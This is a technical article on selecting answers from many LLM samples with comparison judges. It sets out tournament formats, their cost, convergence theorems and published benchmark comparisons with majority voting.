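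A match between k candidates removes k − 1 of them, so choosing one from 64 takes 63 two-way matches, 21 four-way matches or nine eight-way matches. Larger matches also reduce the judge's total reading, because fewer candidates come back for another match. The judge reads 126 candidates in two-way matches, 84 in four-way matches, 72 in eight-way matches and 68 in 16-way matches. The number of verdicts falls much faster than the amount of reading, so larger matches help most with judges that reason at length before each verdict.

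In a match with many solutions, the judge can also consider how many of them reach the same answer. GenSelect prompts the judge to group the solutions by final answer first.

QwQ-32B, one of the judges in the study, has a context window of 40,960 tokens, which must also hold its own reasoning. This limits how many solutions it can compare in one match. Toshniwal and colleagues give it summaries of the solutions rather than their full reasoning, which gave no significant benefit in early tests.

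### Counting matches, rounds and tokens

The table gives the cost of each format for 64 candidates, with one verdict per match.

| Format | Matches | Sequential rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain knockout | 63 | 6 |
| Double elimination | 126 or 127 | 12 or 13 |
| Swiss | 192 | 6 |
| Four opponents each, results counted for both sides | 128 | 1 |
| League, four opponents each | 256 | 1 |
| Round robin | 2,016 | 1 |
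| 16-way knockout | 5 | 2 |

PairJudge RM's knockout needs at most 63 matches, because each match removes at least one candidate, and it often stops earlier. The number of rounds is less predictable. When one group is much larger than the rest, most of its members have no opponent, and the tournament can run well beyond six rounds.

The number of rounds matters when someone is waiting for the answer. Zhou and colleagues report a median of about 200 seconds per call for Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad programming problems. At that speed, a six-round knockout takes about 20 minutes and a one-round format takes just over three, if enough calls can run in parallel. In practice, both take longer because each round lasts as long as its slowest call. Liu and colleagues name this delay as the main limitation of their method.

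Computing cost depends on tokens as well as calls. Let q be the length of the question and instructions, and L the average length of a solution. A pointwise judge reads each solution once, together with the question, so it reads

N(q + L) tokens.

A knockout has N − 1 matches. In each, the judge reads the question and two solutions, and it does so twice if it judges both orders to counter position bias. It therefore reads

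2(N − 1)(q + 2L) tokens.

The knockout costs more by a factor of

2(N − 1)(q + 2L) / (N(q + L)).

If the solutions are much longer than the question, the ratio is close to 4(N − 1)/N, which is 3.5 for 8 candidates and 3.94 for 64. The judge reads two solutions per match and reads every pair twice, once in each order, which gives the factor of 4. With a 200-token question, 2,000-token solutions and 64 candidates, the ratio is 3.76. Judging each pair in only one order halves the ratio.

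This calculation gives the figure of "up to about four times" in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026). It counts only what the judge reads. A two-order knockout also produces nearly twice as many verdicts as pointwise judging, and if the judge writes a long check before each verdict, that writing may take more compute than the reading.

### How much does the format matter?

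Several studies have compared tournament formats on the same candidates, and most found small differences. Toshniwal and colleagues varied the size of each match, with QwQ-32B choosing among 64 of its own candidates on 256 competition problems. Accuracy was 72.1% with two-way matches, 72.6% with four-way, 72.3% with eight-way and 72.1% with 16-way, a range of about one problem. The judge probably makes more mistakes per match when matches are larger, but a correct candidate has to win only two 16-way matches, compared with six two-way ones.

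*Reward Reasoning Model* compares a knockout with Elo ratings on mathematics problems with eight candidates each. The 7B judge reached 88.2% with the knockout and 88.5% with Elo, and the 32B judge reached 90.0% and 90.3%. The Elo ratings use a full round robin, which takes 28 matches for eight candidates, four times as many as a knockout. When each match was decided by a majority of eight verdicts, the knockout scores rose to 88.7% and 90.4%, and Elo with the same voting was only 0.1 points higher for both judges.

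On GPQA's science questions, Chen and colleagues found that the knockout did slightly better with some models and the league with others. They also varied how many opponents each candidate faced in a league of 16. Accuracy stopped improving at about four or five opponents out of a possible 15.

Guan and Du ran the widest set of tests. In their tournament, five prompted verifiers decide each match, each comparing the two candidates on one aspect, such as logical soundness or the handling of units. Every verifier judges the pair in both orders, and a coin toss decides its vote if its two verdicts differ. The candidate with more votes advances. Most of the tests used eight candidates per problem from Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2, with smaller models from the same companies as verifiers.

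Guan and Du ran five random brackets for each problem to test how much accuracy depends on the draw. With candidates from GPT-5.2, accuracy ranged from 80.7% to 84.0% on 150 AIME problems and from 36.6% to 40.9% on 93 problems from HMMT, another mathematics competition. They consider these ranges small and attribute this to most problems having several correct candidates, so if an unlucky draw eliminates one, others remain. But the 4.3-point range on HMMT is not small compared with the tournament's lead there over pointwise verifiers with the same aspects, which was only 3.2 points. The worst of the five brackets did no better than those verifiers.

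They also checked whether each verifier's preferences among every three candidates were *transitive*, meaning not circular. This held for 89% to 98% of triples, depending on the verifier. Three matches have eight possible outcomes and only two are circular, so a judge that tossed a coin for each match would be transitive 75% of the time. Transitivity also doesn't imply accuracy, since a judge that always chose the longer solution would always be transitive. Judge accuracy, a more direct measure, was 78% to 92% for most verifiers, depending on the generator and the subject.

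The comparison of formats covered only chess. In one task, the generator is given the moves of a game without the destination square of the last move, and must supply a legal one. The table gives the results for 300 such problems with candidate answers from GPT-5.2.

| Format | Matches for 8 candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single elimination (plain knockout) | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% |
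| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Round robin, most wins | 28 | 75.7% |
| Coverage | – | 80.0% |

The Swiss result is within the range of the five random brackets, 68.7% to 71.3%, and double elimination is only a point above it. In the other chess task, where a chess program scored the quality of a suggested move, single elimination did best with GPT-5.2's candidates and double elimination did best with Gemini's.

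The round robin, however, beat single elimination by 5.7 points, or 17 of 300 problems, which closes more than half of the remaining gap to coverage. Guan and Du conclude that single elimination captures most of what the full set of comparisons can provide, and it may still be the better tradeoff because it needs only a quarter of the matches. But the format made a much larger difference here than in the other studies. One possible reason is the kind of mistake the judge makes. On this task, the verifiers chose the correct candidate in 88% of its matches against wrong ones. If the remaining mistakes are scattered, a correct candidate that plays all seven others will usually finish near the top, while in a knockout one mistake can eliminate it. On GPQA, a judge may lack the knowledge a question requires, and further matches would then repeat the same mistake.

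The judging criteria affected accuracy more than the bracket did. Guan and Du kept the single-elimination format and the number of calls the same, but replaced the five aspects with five votes on which solution was better overall. On AIME problems with GPT-5.2's candidates, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 69.3%. On the chess task in the table, it fell from 70.0% to 61.7%, a bigger change than the gain from playing all 28 matches.

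## Why should the right answer win more often as samples are added?

In a knockout of 64 candidates, the winner must win six matches. If only one candidate is correct and the judge prefers it 70% of the time, its chance of winning the tournament is 0.7^6, or about 12%. Adding more wrong candidates would only give it more matches to win. Laureti, Mathiesen and Zhang study this kind of problem, where one item is better than all the others, in *Selection by pairwise comparisons with limited resources*. They warn that knockout selection can easily lose the best item in an early round, so their method keeps bringing eliminated items back.

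Choosing among a generator's answers is easier, because any correct candidate is an acceptable winner. Doubling N means the winner must win one more match, but it also doubles the expected number of correct candidates. With p = 0.3, a pool of 64 contains about 19 correct candidates on average. Whether the extra correct candidates outweigh the extra match depends on the judge.

### From one match to a whole knockout

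Chen and colleagues work this out for a plain knockout, starting from a single match between two randomly drawn candidates. Both are correct with probability p², and then the winner is correct whatever the judge decides. Exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), and then the winner is correct with probability c. If both are wrong, so is the winner. The chance that the winner is correct is therefore

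p² + 2p(1 − p)c = p + (2c − 1)p(1 − p).

In the next round, this winner meets the winner of another match. The two come from separate sets of candidates, so they are independent, and the same formula applies with the new value in place of p. A knockout of 64 candidates has six rounds, so the formula is used six times. For p = 0.3 and c = 0.7, the first step gives 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.384. The table shows the remaining steps and the same calculation for two worse judges.

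| N | c = 0.7 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 32 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

A judge with c = 0.5 picks at random, so the tournament does no better than a single sample. With c = 0.4, each round removes more correct candidates than random picking would, so adding samples makes the final answer less likely to be correct.

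The gain from each doubling of N is (2c − 1)p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. With c = 0.7, a doubling adds 10 percentage points at p = 0.5 but only 3.6 points at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9. The difference arises because the judge matters only when one candidate is correct and the other is wrong, which is true of half of all pairs at p = 0.5 but only 18% at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9.

On very hard questions, each doubling of N multiplies the chance of success by about 2c. If p = 0.01 and c = 0.7, the knockout succeeds only 7% of the time at N = 64, although the pool contains a correct candidate 47% of the time. On very easy questions, each doubling multiplies the chance of failure by about 2(1 − c), which is 0.6 for the same judge.

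### When more votes help and when they hurt

Majority voting picks the answer that appears most often among the N samples. As N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the generator's probability of producing it. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses this to prove that, when there is only one rival answer, the vote's accuracy tends to 1 if the correct answer is more likely than the rival, to 0 if it is less likely, and to 1/2 if the two are equally likely.

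Chen and colleagues give an example in which the generator produces the correct answer 45% of the time and one wrong answer 46% of the time. The majority vote is almost certain to be wrong with enough samples, but that takes a very large number. If the other 9% of samples are scattered over rare answers, the vote is right about 47% of the time at N = 64, which is slightly more often than a single sample. This falls to about 37% at N = 1,000 and 15% at N = 10,000. A knockout with c = 0.7 would be right 92% of the time on the same question at N = 64, because it doesn't require the correct answer to be the most common.

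Reversing the two percentages makes the vote converge to the correct answer, just as slowly. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, prove that majority voting succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ once

N ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the correct answer's lead over the next most likely answer. For a lead of one percentage point and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 60,000 samples. For a lead of 20 points, it comes to 150. They also prove that best-of-N needs only about 1/Δ samples, but for a scorer that always ranks the correct answer highest, which real judges don't do.

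Majority voting makes a correct answer less likely on many real questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the problems for the Qwen model and 66% for the Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy rose a great deal on a few problems.

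*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) studied voting over five samples from small models. In 80–90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. In 42–67% of the harmful cases, the correct answer was among the five samples, and a good judge could have picked it.

Voting can also lower the average for a stronger model. On the chess task with legal moves, Guan and Du report 57.3% for a single answer from GPT-5.2 and 52.7% for a vote among eight answers.

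### How accurate must the judge be to match a vote?

When the correct answer is already the most common, voting is hard to beat. Suppose p = 0.6 and all wrong candidates give the same answer. The next table shows the vote's accuracy and how accurate the judge must be for a plain knockout to match it.

| N | Majority voting | Judge accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.8% | 0.55 |
| 8 | 71.0% | 0.58 |
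| 16 | 78.7% | 0.61 |
| 32 | 87.2% | 0.64 |
| 64 | 94.6% | 0.68 |

At N = 64, a knockout using a judge with c = 0.6 would be much more accurate than a single sample but less accurate than majority voting. The judge accuracy a knockout needs to match the vote keeps rising with N, because the vote's chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of samples, while the knockout's falls by a roughly constant factor with each doubling. If the correct answer is the most common one, the vote therefore eventually overtakes a knockout with any fixed judge accuracy below 100%.

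*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) gives an example of selection that falls short of break-even. Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters each drew eight samples and then chose the best one themselves. In six comparisons, they scored 2.4 to 14.1 points below majority voting with the same number of tokens. Three of the six differences were clearly larger than chance would explain.

These break-even figures apply to a plain knockout. The calculation is different under PairJudge RM's pairing rule, which never matches candidates with the same final answer. If there is only one wrong answer, every match is between a correct candidate and a wrong one. If the judge eliminates exactly one candidate per match, the tournament continues until one answer has no candidates left. To beat b wrong candidates, the correct answer must win b matches before it loses all its own candidates, which is equivalent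 to winning at least b out of N − 1 matches.

The next table compares the three methods at N = 64, with one rival answer and c = 0.7.

| p | Majority voting | Plain knockout | PairJudge RM's pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | under 0.1% | 72% | 9% |
| 0.3 | under 0.1% | 84% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 5% | 90% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 96% | over 99.9% |

For large N, the correct answer wins under this pairing rule if p + c is greater than 1. At p = 0.6, the rule matches the vote with a judge accuracy of about 0.54, and even a judge choosing at random would reach 87%. When the wrong candidates disagree with each other, they are also paired together and eliminate one another, so the correct answer is more likely to win than the table suggests.

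### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about the plain knockout on a single question. Both assume that the generator has a nonzero probability p of producing a correct candidate, and that the judge is right more than half the time on every possible pair of a correct and a wrong candidate. We write c for the judge's lowest accuracy on any such pair.

Theorem 2.3 covers the case where both the number of samples and the number of verdicts per match, K, increase:

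chance of failure ≤ (1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ e^(−2K(c − 0.5)²).

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. The second comes from following one correct candidate's path to the final, which has ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches, one per round. If the correct candidate wins every match on this path against a wrong opponent, the final winner is correct. The exponential bounds the chance that most of the K verdicts in one match are wrong. The first term shrinks exponentially with N, and the second with K.

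For p = 0.3 and c = 0.7, a tournament with 16 candidates and K = 64 verdicts per match is guaranteed to fail less than 3% of the time, using 15 × 64 = 960 verdicts in total. K has to be large because the bound requires one correct candidate to win every match on its path, whereas in a real tournament another correct candidate can still win if that one is eliminated.

Theorem 2.4 uses the recursion instead and keeps K fixed. It shows that the chance of failure still tends to zero as N grows, but only as a power law. For a failure rate δ below one half and one verdict per match, it is enough that

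log₂ N ≥ ln(max(1/(2p), 1)) / ln(1 + (c − 0.5)) + ln(1/(2δ)) / −ln(1 − (c − 0.5)).

The first term bounds the number of rounds needed to raise the share of correct candidates to one half, and the second bounds the number needed to get from there to 1 − δ. For p = 0.3, c = 0.7 and a 5% failure rate, the formula gives 16,384 candidates, but applying the recursion directly shows that 512 are enough. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding the shape of the curve but much too pessimistic as a guide to how many samples to draw.

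If the majority of several verdicts decides each match, the same theorem holds with the majority's accuracy in place of c. At c = 0.7, the majority of three independent verdicts is right 78.4% of the time, which raises the knockout's accuracy at N = 64 from 84% to 95%. A fourth verdict doesn't improve accuracy if a coin toss settles ties, because the extra ties cancel out the benefit.

### Which mistakes can a league survive?

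The knockout theorems fail if the judge prefers even one wrong candidate to a correct one more than half the time. The league, in which each candidate plays several random opponents and the best average result wins, has a different requirement. Chen and colleagues consider each candidate's average win rate against opponents drawn from the same generator. They assume that, with some probability s > 0, the generator produces a correct candidate whose average win rate is higher than that of every wrong candidate by at least a margin g. With K random opponents for each candidate, Theorem 3.3 states that

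chance of failure ≤ (1 − s)^N + 2N e^(−Kg²/8) + 2N e^(−(N − 1)g²/8).

The first term accounts for pools without such a strong correct candidate, the second for bad luck in the K comparisons, and the third for pools whose candidates are not typical of the generator.

With one rival answer, the margin g is c − 0.5, whatever p is. For c = 0.7, the third term of the bound alone stays above 1 until N reaches about 1,600, so the theorem guarantees nothing at ordinary sample counts. In practice, leagues work with far fewer candidates.

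An example from Chen and colleagues shows that the correct answer can win a league even if the judge usually prefers one of the wrong answers to it. A generator gives the correct answer A 20% of the time, a wrong answer B 20% of the time and another wrong answer C 60% of the time. The judge prefers A to B in only 40% of their matches, but prefers A to C in 90%. It chooses B over C half the time. The average win rates are then 0.72 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.42 for C. A wins the league because its wins against C make up for its losses to B.

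In a knockout on the same question, A's chance of winning rises from 20% to 50% at N = 8 and 63% at N = 64. It then falls to 49% at N = 1,024 and eventually towards zero, because the early rounds remove most of the C candidates and A increasingly has to face B.

The league can fail where the knockout succeeds. In another example from the paper, the answers have the same frequencies as before, but the judge prefers A to each of B and C 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. The league chooses B, which has the highest average win rate (0.72, against 0.58 for A) because it usually beats C, the most common answer. The knockout still converges to A, but slowly. With c = 0.6 and p = 0.2, its accuracy is only 44% at N = 64.

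### Does a real judge meet the assumptions?

Published figures for judge accuracy are averages, but the knockout theorems require more than a good average. Zhou and colleagues, for example, measured 86% accuracy on only about 60 problems. A judge could reach that figure by being right almost every time on most problems and usually wrong on a few.

The judge's average accuracy on mixed pairs can also change during the tournament. In the example with the blind spot for B, the judge is right in 78% of mixed pairs in the first round. By the seventh round, most of the remaining wrong candidates give answer B, and the judge is right in only 46% of mixed pairs. Testing the judge on randomly drawn pairs would give the 78% figure but would not reveal the later drop.

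Surviving candidates have already won earlier comparisons, so the wrong ones among them may be especially persuasive to the judge. Correct survivors are also likely to be clearer or more complete than average, which has the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues expect survivors of both kinds to be stronger, so they give more weight to later rounds when they estimate a judge's accuracy on a question.

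Theorem 2.3 also assumes that errors in repeated verdicts on the same pair are independent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times, in random order, to measure how much their verdicts varied. On average, about 14% of verdicts disagreed with the most common verdict for that pair. But for the median pair, the figure was only 4% with one model and 6% with the other, because the variation was concentrated in a few pairs. One model gave the same verdict every time on 8 pairs, and the other did so on 10.

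Repeated verdicts show which answer the judge tends to prefer when a pair is unstable, but on a stable pair the judge gives the same verdict again, so 50 more will not correct a wrong one. The pairs were chosen to be close in quality, so judges may be more stable on ordinary pairs.

Results from tournaments suggest the same limit. With a single model as judge, Chen and colleagues found no benefit from more than two verdicts per match. Two were enough to show the candidates in both orders, and at the low temperature they used, further verdicts were nearly copies of the earlier ones. Guan and Du compared one general verdict per match with five, using candidates from GPT-5.2. The extra verdicts raised accuracy from 66.7% to 69.3% on AIME and from 28.0% to 31.2% on HMMT. If verdicts were independent and each was right 70% of the time, the gains should have been much larger, because a majority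 of five would be right 84% of the time.

Using different models as judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine models from seven families made mistakes on the same items. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is r, then k judges carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli found r = 0.39 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. At this correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong label. The result was similar, at 2.0 votes, when the judges chose between pairs of answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) arrived at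 3.5 effective judges for a panel of ten.

*Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) considers a judge that gives one fixed and possibly wrong verdict for each pair, so repeating a question doesn't help. A sorting method could recover the true order of n items with high probability if repeated verdicts were independent, but it can't with fixed verdicts, because only one unreliable comparison separates two neighbours in the ranking. The ordering that best fits all the verdicts is still close to the true one. With high probability, it places every item within a constant multiple of log n positions of its true rank.

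A roughly correct ranking is enough to select a right answer when many correct candidates share the top, but it may not be enough when only one candidate is correct. This is a reason to compare each candidate with several others instead of repeating the same match, provided that mistakes in different matches are independent.

### Why accuracy on a benchmark levels off below 100%

The recursion applies to one question at a time. As N grows, accuracy on a question approaches 100% if p > 0 and c is above one half for every mixed pair. If c is below one half for every mixed pair, accuracy approaches zero unless every candidate is correct. A question with p = 0 stays unsolved. A benchmark contains a mixture of these questions. Suppose p = 0.3 for every question, with c = 0.7 on half of them and c = 0.4 on the rest. Average accuracy would rise from 30% to 47% at N = 64 and level off at 50%.

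Applying the formula to a benchmark's averages can therefore give a badly wrong prediction. On the chess task, GPT-5.2's single-sample accuracy was 57.3%, and Guan and Du's verifiers were right in 88% of mixed matches. If every question had these values, a knockout of eight would reach 97% accuracy, but it actually reached 70.0%. Even coverage was only 80.0%, because the generator solves some questions nearly every time and others almost never.

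Guan and Du also split the failures of a 16-candidate tournament by whether any candidate was correct. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2's candidates, as a percentage of all questions.

| Benchmark | No correct candidate | Correct candidate not chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 13.3% | 1.3% |
| HMMT | 57.0% | 1.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 72.0% | 12.7% |
| Chess, legal moves | 19.0% | 8.7% |

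On HMMT, a perfect judge would have raised the score by only about one point. A better judge could have helped much more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, although most failures there also came from the generator.

Some questions without a correct candidate at N = 16 would get one with more samples, but others are blind spots that more samples alone would never solve. In their study of sampling diversity, Wang and colleagues show that varying the prompt can reduce the number of blind spots, because a different prompt may lead the generator to an approach it wouldn't otherwise try. They found that this variety doesn't generally help majority voting, which needs candidates to agree.

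Chen and colleagues tested whether failed assumptions explain the plateau in their results. On GPQA, the accuracy of a mixture of two models rose from 45% to 55% as N went from 1 to 64. They then kept only the questions where some but not all candidates were correct and the estimated judge accuracy was above one half. In new runs on these questions, accuracy rose from 55% to 80%. Raising the threshold for judge accuracy to 0.6 or 0.7 brought the plateau closer to 100%. The remaining gap is unsurprising because they could estimate judge accuracy only from the matches that took place.

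Whether the judge is likely to meet the requirement also depends on the question's subject. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, the knockout improved steadily with N in engineering for every model tested. In philosophy, one model gained more than the others. The researchers suggest that a judge can compare two chains of engineering calculations even if it couldn't have produced the right one itself, but that c may be near or below one half when a question depends on a fact the judge doesn't know.

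## How much does a comparing judge gain over majority voting as samples increase?

On MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems, PairJudge RM beat majority voting by 2.9 percentage points with 16 samples per question and by 4.3 points with 64. On the harder OlympiadBench, the gain rose from 0.9 to 1.5 points. Other studies report gains between roughly zero and 17 points, but most give figures for only one or two sample counts, so they are better evidence of the gain's size than of how it grows.

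### PairJudge RM with 16, 32 and 64 candidates

Liu and colleagues applied majority voting, eight reward models and their trained judge to candidates from three generators: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They report results for each generator separately, and the table below averages them. All values are percentages except the gains, which are in percentage points and rounded after subtraction.

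| Benchmark | N | Majority voting | PairJudge RM | Gain over majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 0 |
| MATH-500 | 16 | 68.2 | 71.1 | 2.9 |
| MATH-500 | 32 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 3.6 |
| MATH-500 | 64 | 70.1 | 74.5 | 4.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 1 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 0 |
| OlympiadBench | 16 | 32.0 | 32.8 | 0.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 32 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 0.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 64 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 1.5 |

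Majority voting alone achieves most of the judge's improvement over a single sample. With 64 candidates on MATH-500, voting is 11.9 points more accurate than a single sample, and the judge is 16.2 points more accurate. On OlympiadBench, the gains are 8.7 points for voting and 10.2 for the judge.

Averaged over all three values of N, the judge beats majority voting by 3.6 points on MATH-500 and 1.1 on OlympiadBench. The paper's headline figures are larger, at 6.7 and 3.9 points, because they compare the judge with the best reward model rather than with voting. None of the eight reward models did as well as voting on average.

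Averaged over N, the judge beats majority voting on both benchmarks and with every generator, but it loses in two of the 18 combinations of benchmark, generator and N. Both losses are on OlympiadBench, by 0.5 points with Qwen's candidates at N = 32 and by 1.7 points with those of the 70B Llama model at N = 16. Liu and colleagues' statement that the judge consistently beats voting is therefore true of the averages but not of every combination.

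Some of the judge's gain could be luck, since an accuracy of 70% measured on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points. The difference between the judge and majority voting is less noisy, because both choose from the same candidates and agree on most questions. Suppose that only the judge was right on 8% of the questions, and only majority voting was right on 4%. The judge's gain would be 4 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. With a single generator, a 4-point gain would be fairly clear, but a 2-point gain could be luck. This is only a rough guide, because the paper doesn't report how often one method was right and the other wrong.

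Averaging over three generators reduces the noise further, but not as much as tripling the number of questions would, because all three generators answer the same 500. The judge's lead at N = 64 is therefore very probably real. The growth from 2.9 to 4.3 points is less certain. It comes from the two Llama generators, since the gain with Qwen's candidates stayed between 2 and 3 points. Liu and colleagues say in an appendix that they report averages over three runs. However, all 18 MATH-500 accuracies for voting and the judge are exact multiples of 0.2. A single run over 500 questions always produces such multiples, while an average of three runs usually would not.

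The paper also sorts the MATH-500 problems into quarters by the share of wrong answers among 64 candidates. Averaged over the two Llama generators, the judge got nearly every problem right in the easiest quarter, 95% in the second, 76% in the third and 16% in the hardest. The better of two reward models reached 87%, 53% and 10% in the three harder quarters. The paper doesn't give these figures for voting, but a majority vote is always right when more than half the candidates are correct. A judge can therefore at best equal voting on the easiest problems, so its gain has to come from harder problems where some candidates are still correct.

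The judge's training seems to matter at least as much as N. For their comparison with a pointwise critic, Liu and colleagues trained a second pairwise judge using only questions from the MATH training set. With Qwen's candidates, it scored 78.3%, 78.9% and 79.2% on MATH-500 at the three values of N. These scores are 0.9, 1.3 and 1.2 points above majority voting, about half the gain of the full PairJudge RM with the same generator. The two judges differ by only a few questions at each N, but the full judge is ahead at all three.

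### Judges compared at a single value of N

*Reward Reasoning Model* tested its RRM judges, which were also specially trained, on 32 candidate answers per question. The PPE benchmark supplied the candidates, so every selector chose from the same set. The RRMs chose an answer by knockout tournament. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each selector returned a correct answer.

| Selector | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA |
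|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 67.0 | 56.3 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 64.8 | 56.9 | 46.3 |
| RRM-7B | 69.1 | 82.0 | 49.2 |
| RRM-32B | 81.3 | 89.8 | 61.1 |
| RRM-32B, five verdicts per match | 83.0 | 91.8 | 64.3 |

Replacing the 7B judge with the 32B judge raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points, two to three times PairJudge RM's total gain over majority voting on MATH-500. The choice of judge can therefore matter more than doubling the number of samples again.

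But the test includes neither majority voting nor coverage. The RRMs score 26 to 34 points higher than the Skywork reward model on MATH, but majority voting might have achieved much of that gain. On GPQA, where RRM-7B picked the correct answer in only 57.9% of pairs, voting might even have done better than the judge.

The same paper compares judging with voting in a smaller test, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight candidate answers to each MATH question. Majority voting chose the correct answer on 86.8% of questions. At least one candidate was correct on 91.7%, so no selector could gain more than 4.9 points over voting. With eight verdicts per match, RRM-7B gained 1.9 points over voting and RRM-32B gained 3.6.

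That test also included two process reward models built for mathematics, which score each step of a solution. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 87.8% and the 72-billion-parameter model reached 88.5%, close to RRM-7B's 88.7%. A good pointwise scorer can therefore beat voting too, so comparison accounts for only part of RRM-7B's gain over voting.

The next table compares these results with two others for which both voting and coverage are available. The last column shows the share of the gap between voting and coverage that the judge closes.

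| Judge | Specially trained? | Task | N | Majority voting | Judge | Coverage | Distance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | yes | MATH | 8 | 86.8 | 88.7 | 91.7 | 39% |
| RRM-32B | yes | MATH | 8 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 91.7 | 73% |
| QwQ-32B with GenSelect | no | 256 competition problems | 64 | 68.4 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini, five aspects | no | legal chess moves | 8 | 52.7 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 63% |

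The GenSelect result comes from Toshniwal and colleagues, who had QwQ-32B choose among 64 of its own candidates. They repeated the whole selection eight times and took the most common result. A single selection scored 72.1%, which recovers 22% of the distance. The same model scored 69.1% when it judged each solution separately, only 0.7 points above majority voting. A reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 66.8%, which is below majority voting.

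GenSelect gains more points over voting than RRM-32B does but recovers a much smaller share of the gap between voting and coverage. Part of the reason is the number of candidates. Coverage rises with N, but many of the questions it adds by N = 64 have only one or two correct candidates among more than sixty wrong ones, and these are the hardest for any judge. A judge could therefore gain more points as N grows and still recover a smaller share of the gap.

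### Prompted judges as the number of candidates grows

Chen and colleagues cover the widest range of sample counts, using plain knockout tournaments in which the models that generate the candidates also judge them, without special training. With an equal mix of Llama3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on GPQA rose from 45% to 55%, an average of 1.7 points per doubling of the sample count. QwQ-32B, tested on the smaller "diamond" set of GPQA questions, rose from 60% to 72% with 16 candidates, or 3 points per doubling. Both gains are over a single sample.

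The paper plots the voting results without listing the figures, but it does describe how the curves compare. With four of the five choices of model, the knockout was consistently more accurate than voting on the same number of candidates. The exception was Llama3.1 on its own, whose knockout did not consistently beat voting. Its accuracy also improved as N grew, so its verdicts carried some information.

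Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict also helped. The advantage over an immediate verdict was clearest with many candidates, probably because small improvements in each verdict add up over the rounds.

Chen and colleagues ran each tournament only once because of the cost, and they give no error bars. They took the results for smaller N from the earlier rounds of the same tournament. Each first-round match in a knockout of 64 is a complete knockout of two candidates, and each second-round winner has won a complete knockout of four. One run therefore gives 32 trials for N = 2, 16 for N = 4, and so on, down to one for N = 64. The curves are smoothest at the left, and the last point, which matters most for judging whether accuracy is still rising, is not averaged over multiple trials.

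The same reasoning helps interpret a graph in *Reward Reasoning Model*, which shows accuracy on MATH improving after each round of an eight-candidate knockout. N is fixed at eight, but each survivor of the first, second and third rounds has won a knockout of two, four and eight candidates respectively. If the graph shows the survivors' average accuracy, it also shows the knockout's accuracy at N = 2, 4 and 8.

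Toshniwal and colleagues report accuracies for both majority voting and GenSelect at N = 8, 16 and 64, using two generators that judge their own answers. They published these results for other purposes, but the results are enough to plot a short curve for GenSelect.

| N | QwQ-32B: voting | QwQ-32B: selection | Gain | DeepSeek-R1: voting | DeepSeek-R1: selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
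| 8 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 3.1 | 82.8 | 85.9 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 66.8 | 71.9 | 5.1 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 2.7 |
| 64 | 68.4 | 73.0 | 4.6 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 3.1 |

The selection figures combine 8 repeated selections at N = 8, 16 at N = 16 and 32 at N = 64. This is why QwQ-32B's score at N = 64 differs slightly from the 73.4% in the earlier table.

With DeepSeek-R1, the judge's choices were correct on 8, 7 and 8 more problems out of 256 than majority voting, so the gain barely changed as the number of candidates increased eightfold. With QwQ-32B, the gain rose from 8 problems to 13, then slipped to 12. Neither generator showed the steady growth between 16 and 64 candidates seen with PairJudge RM on MATH-500.

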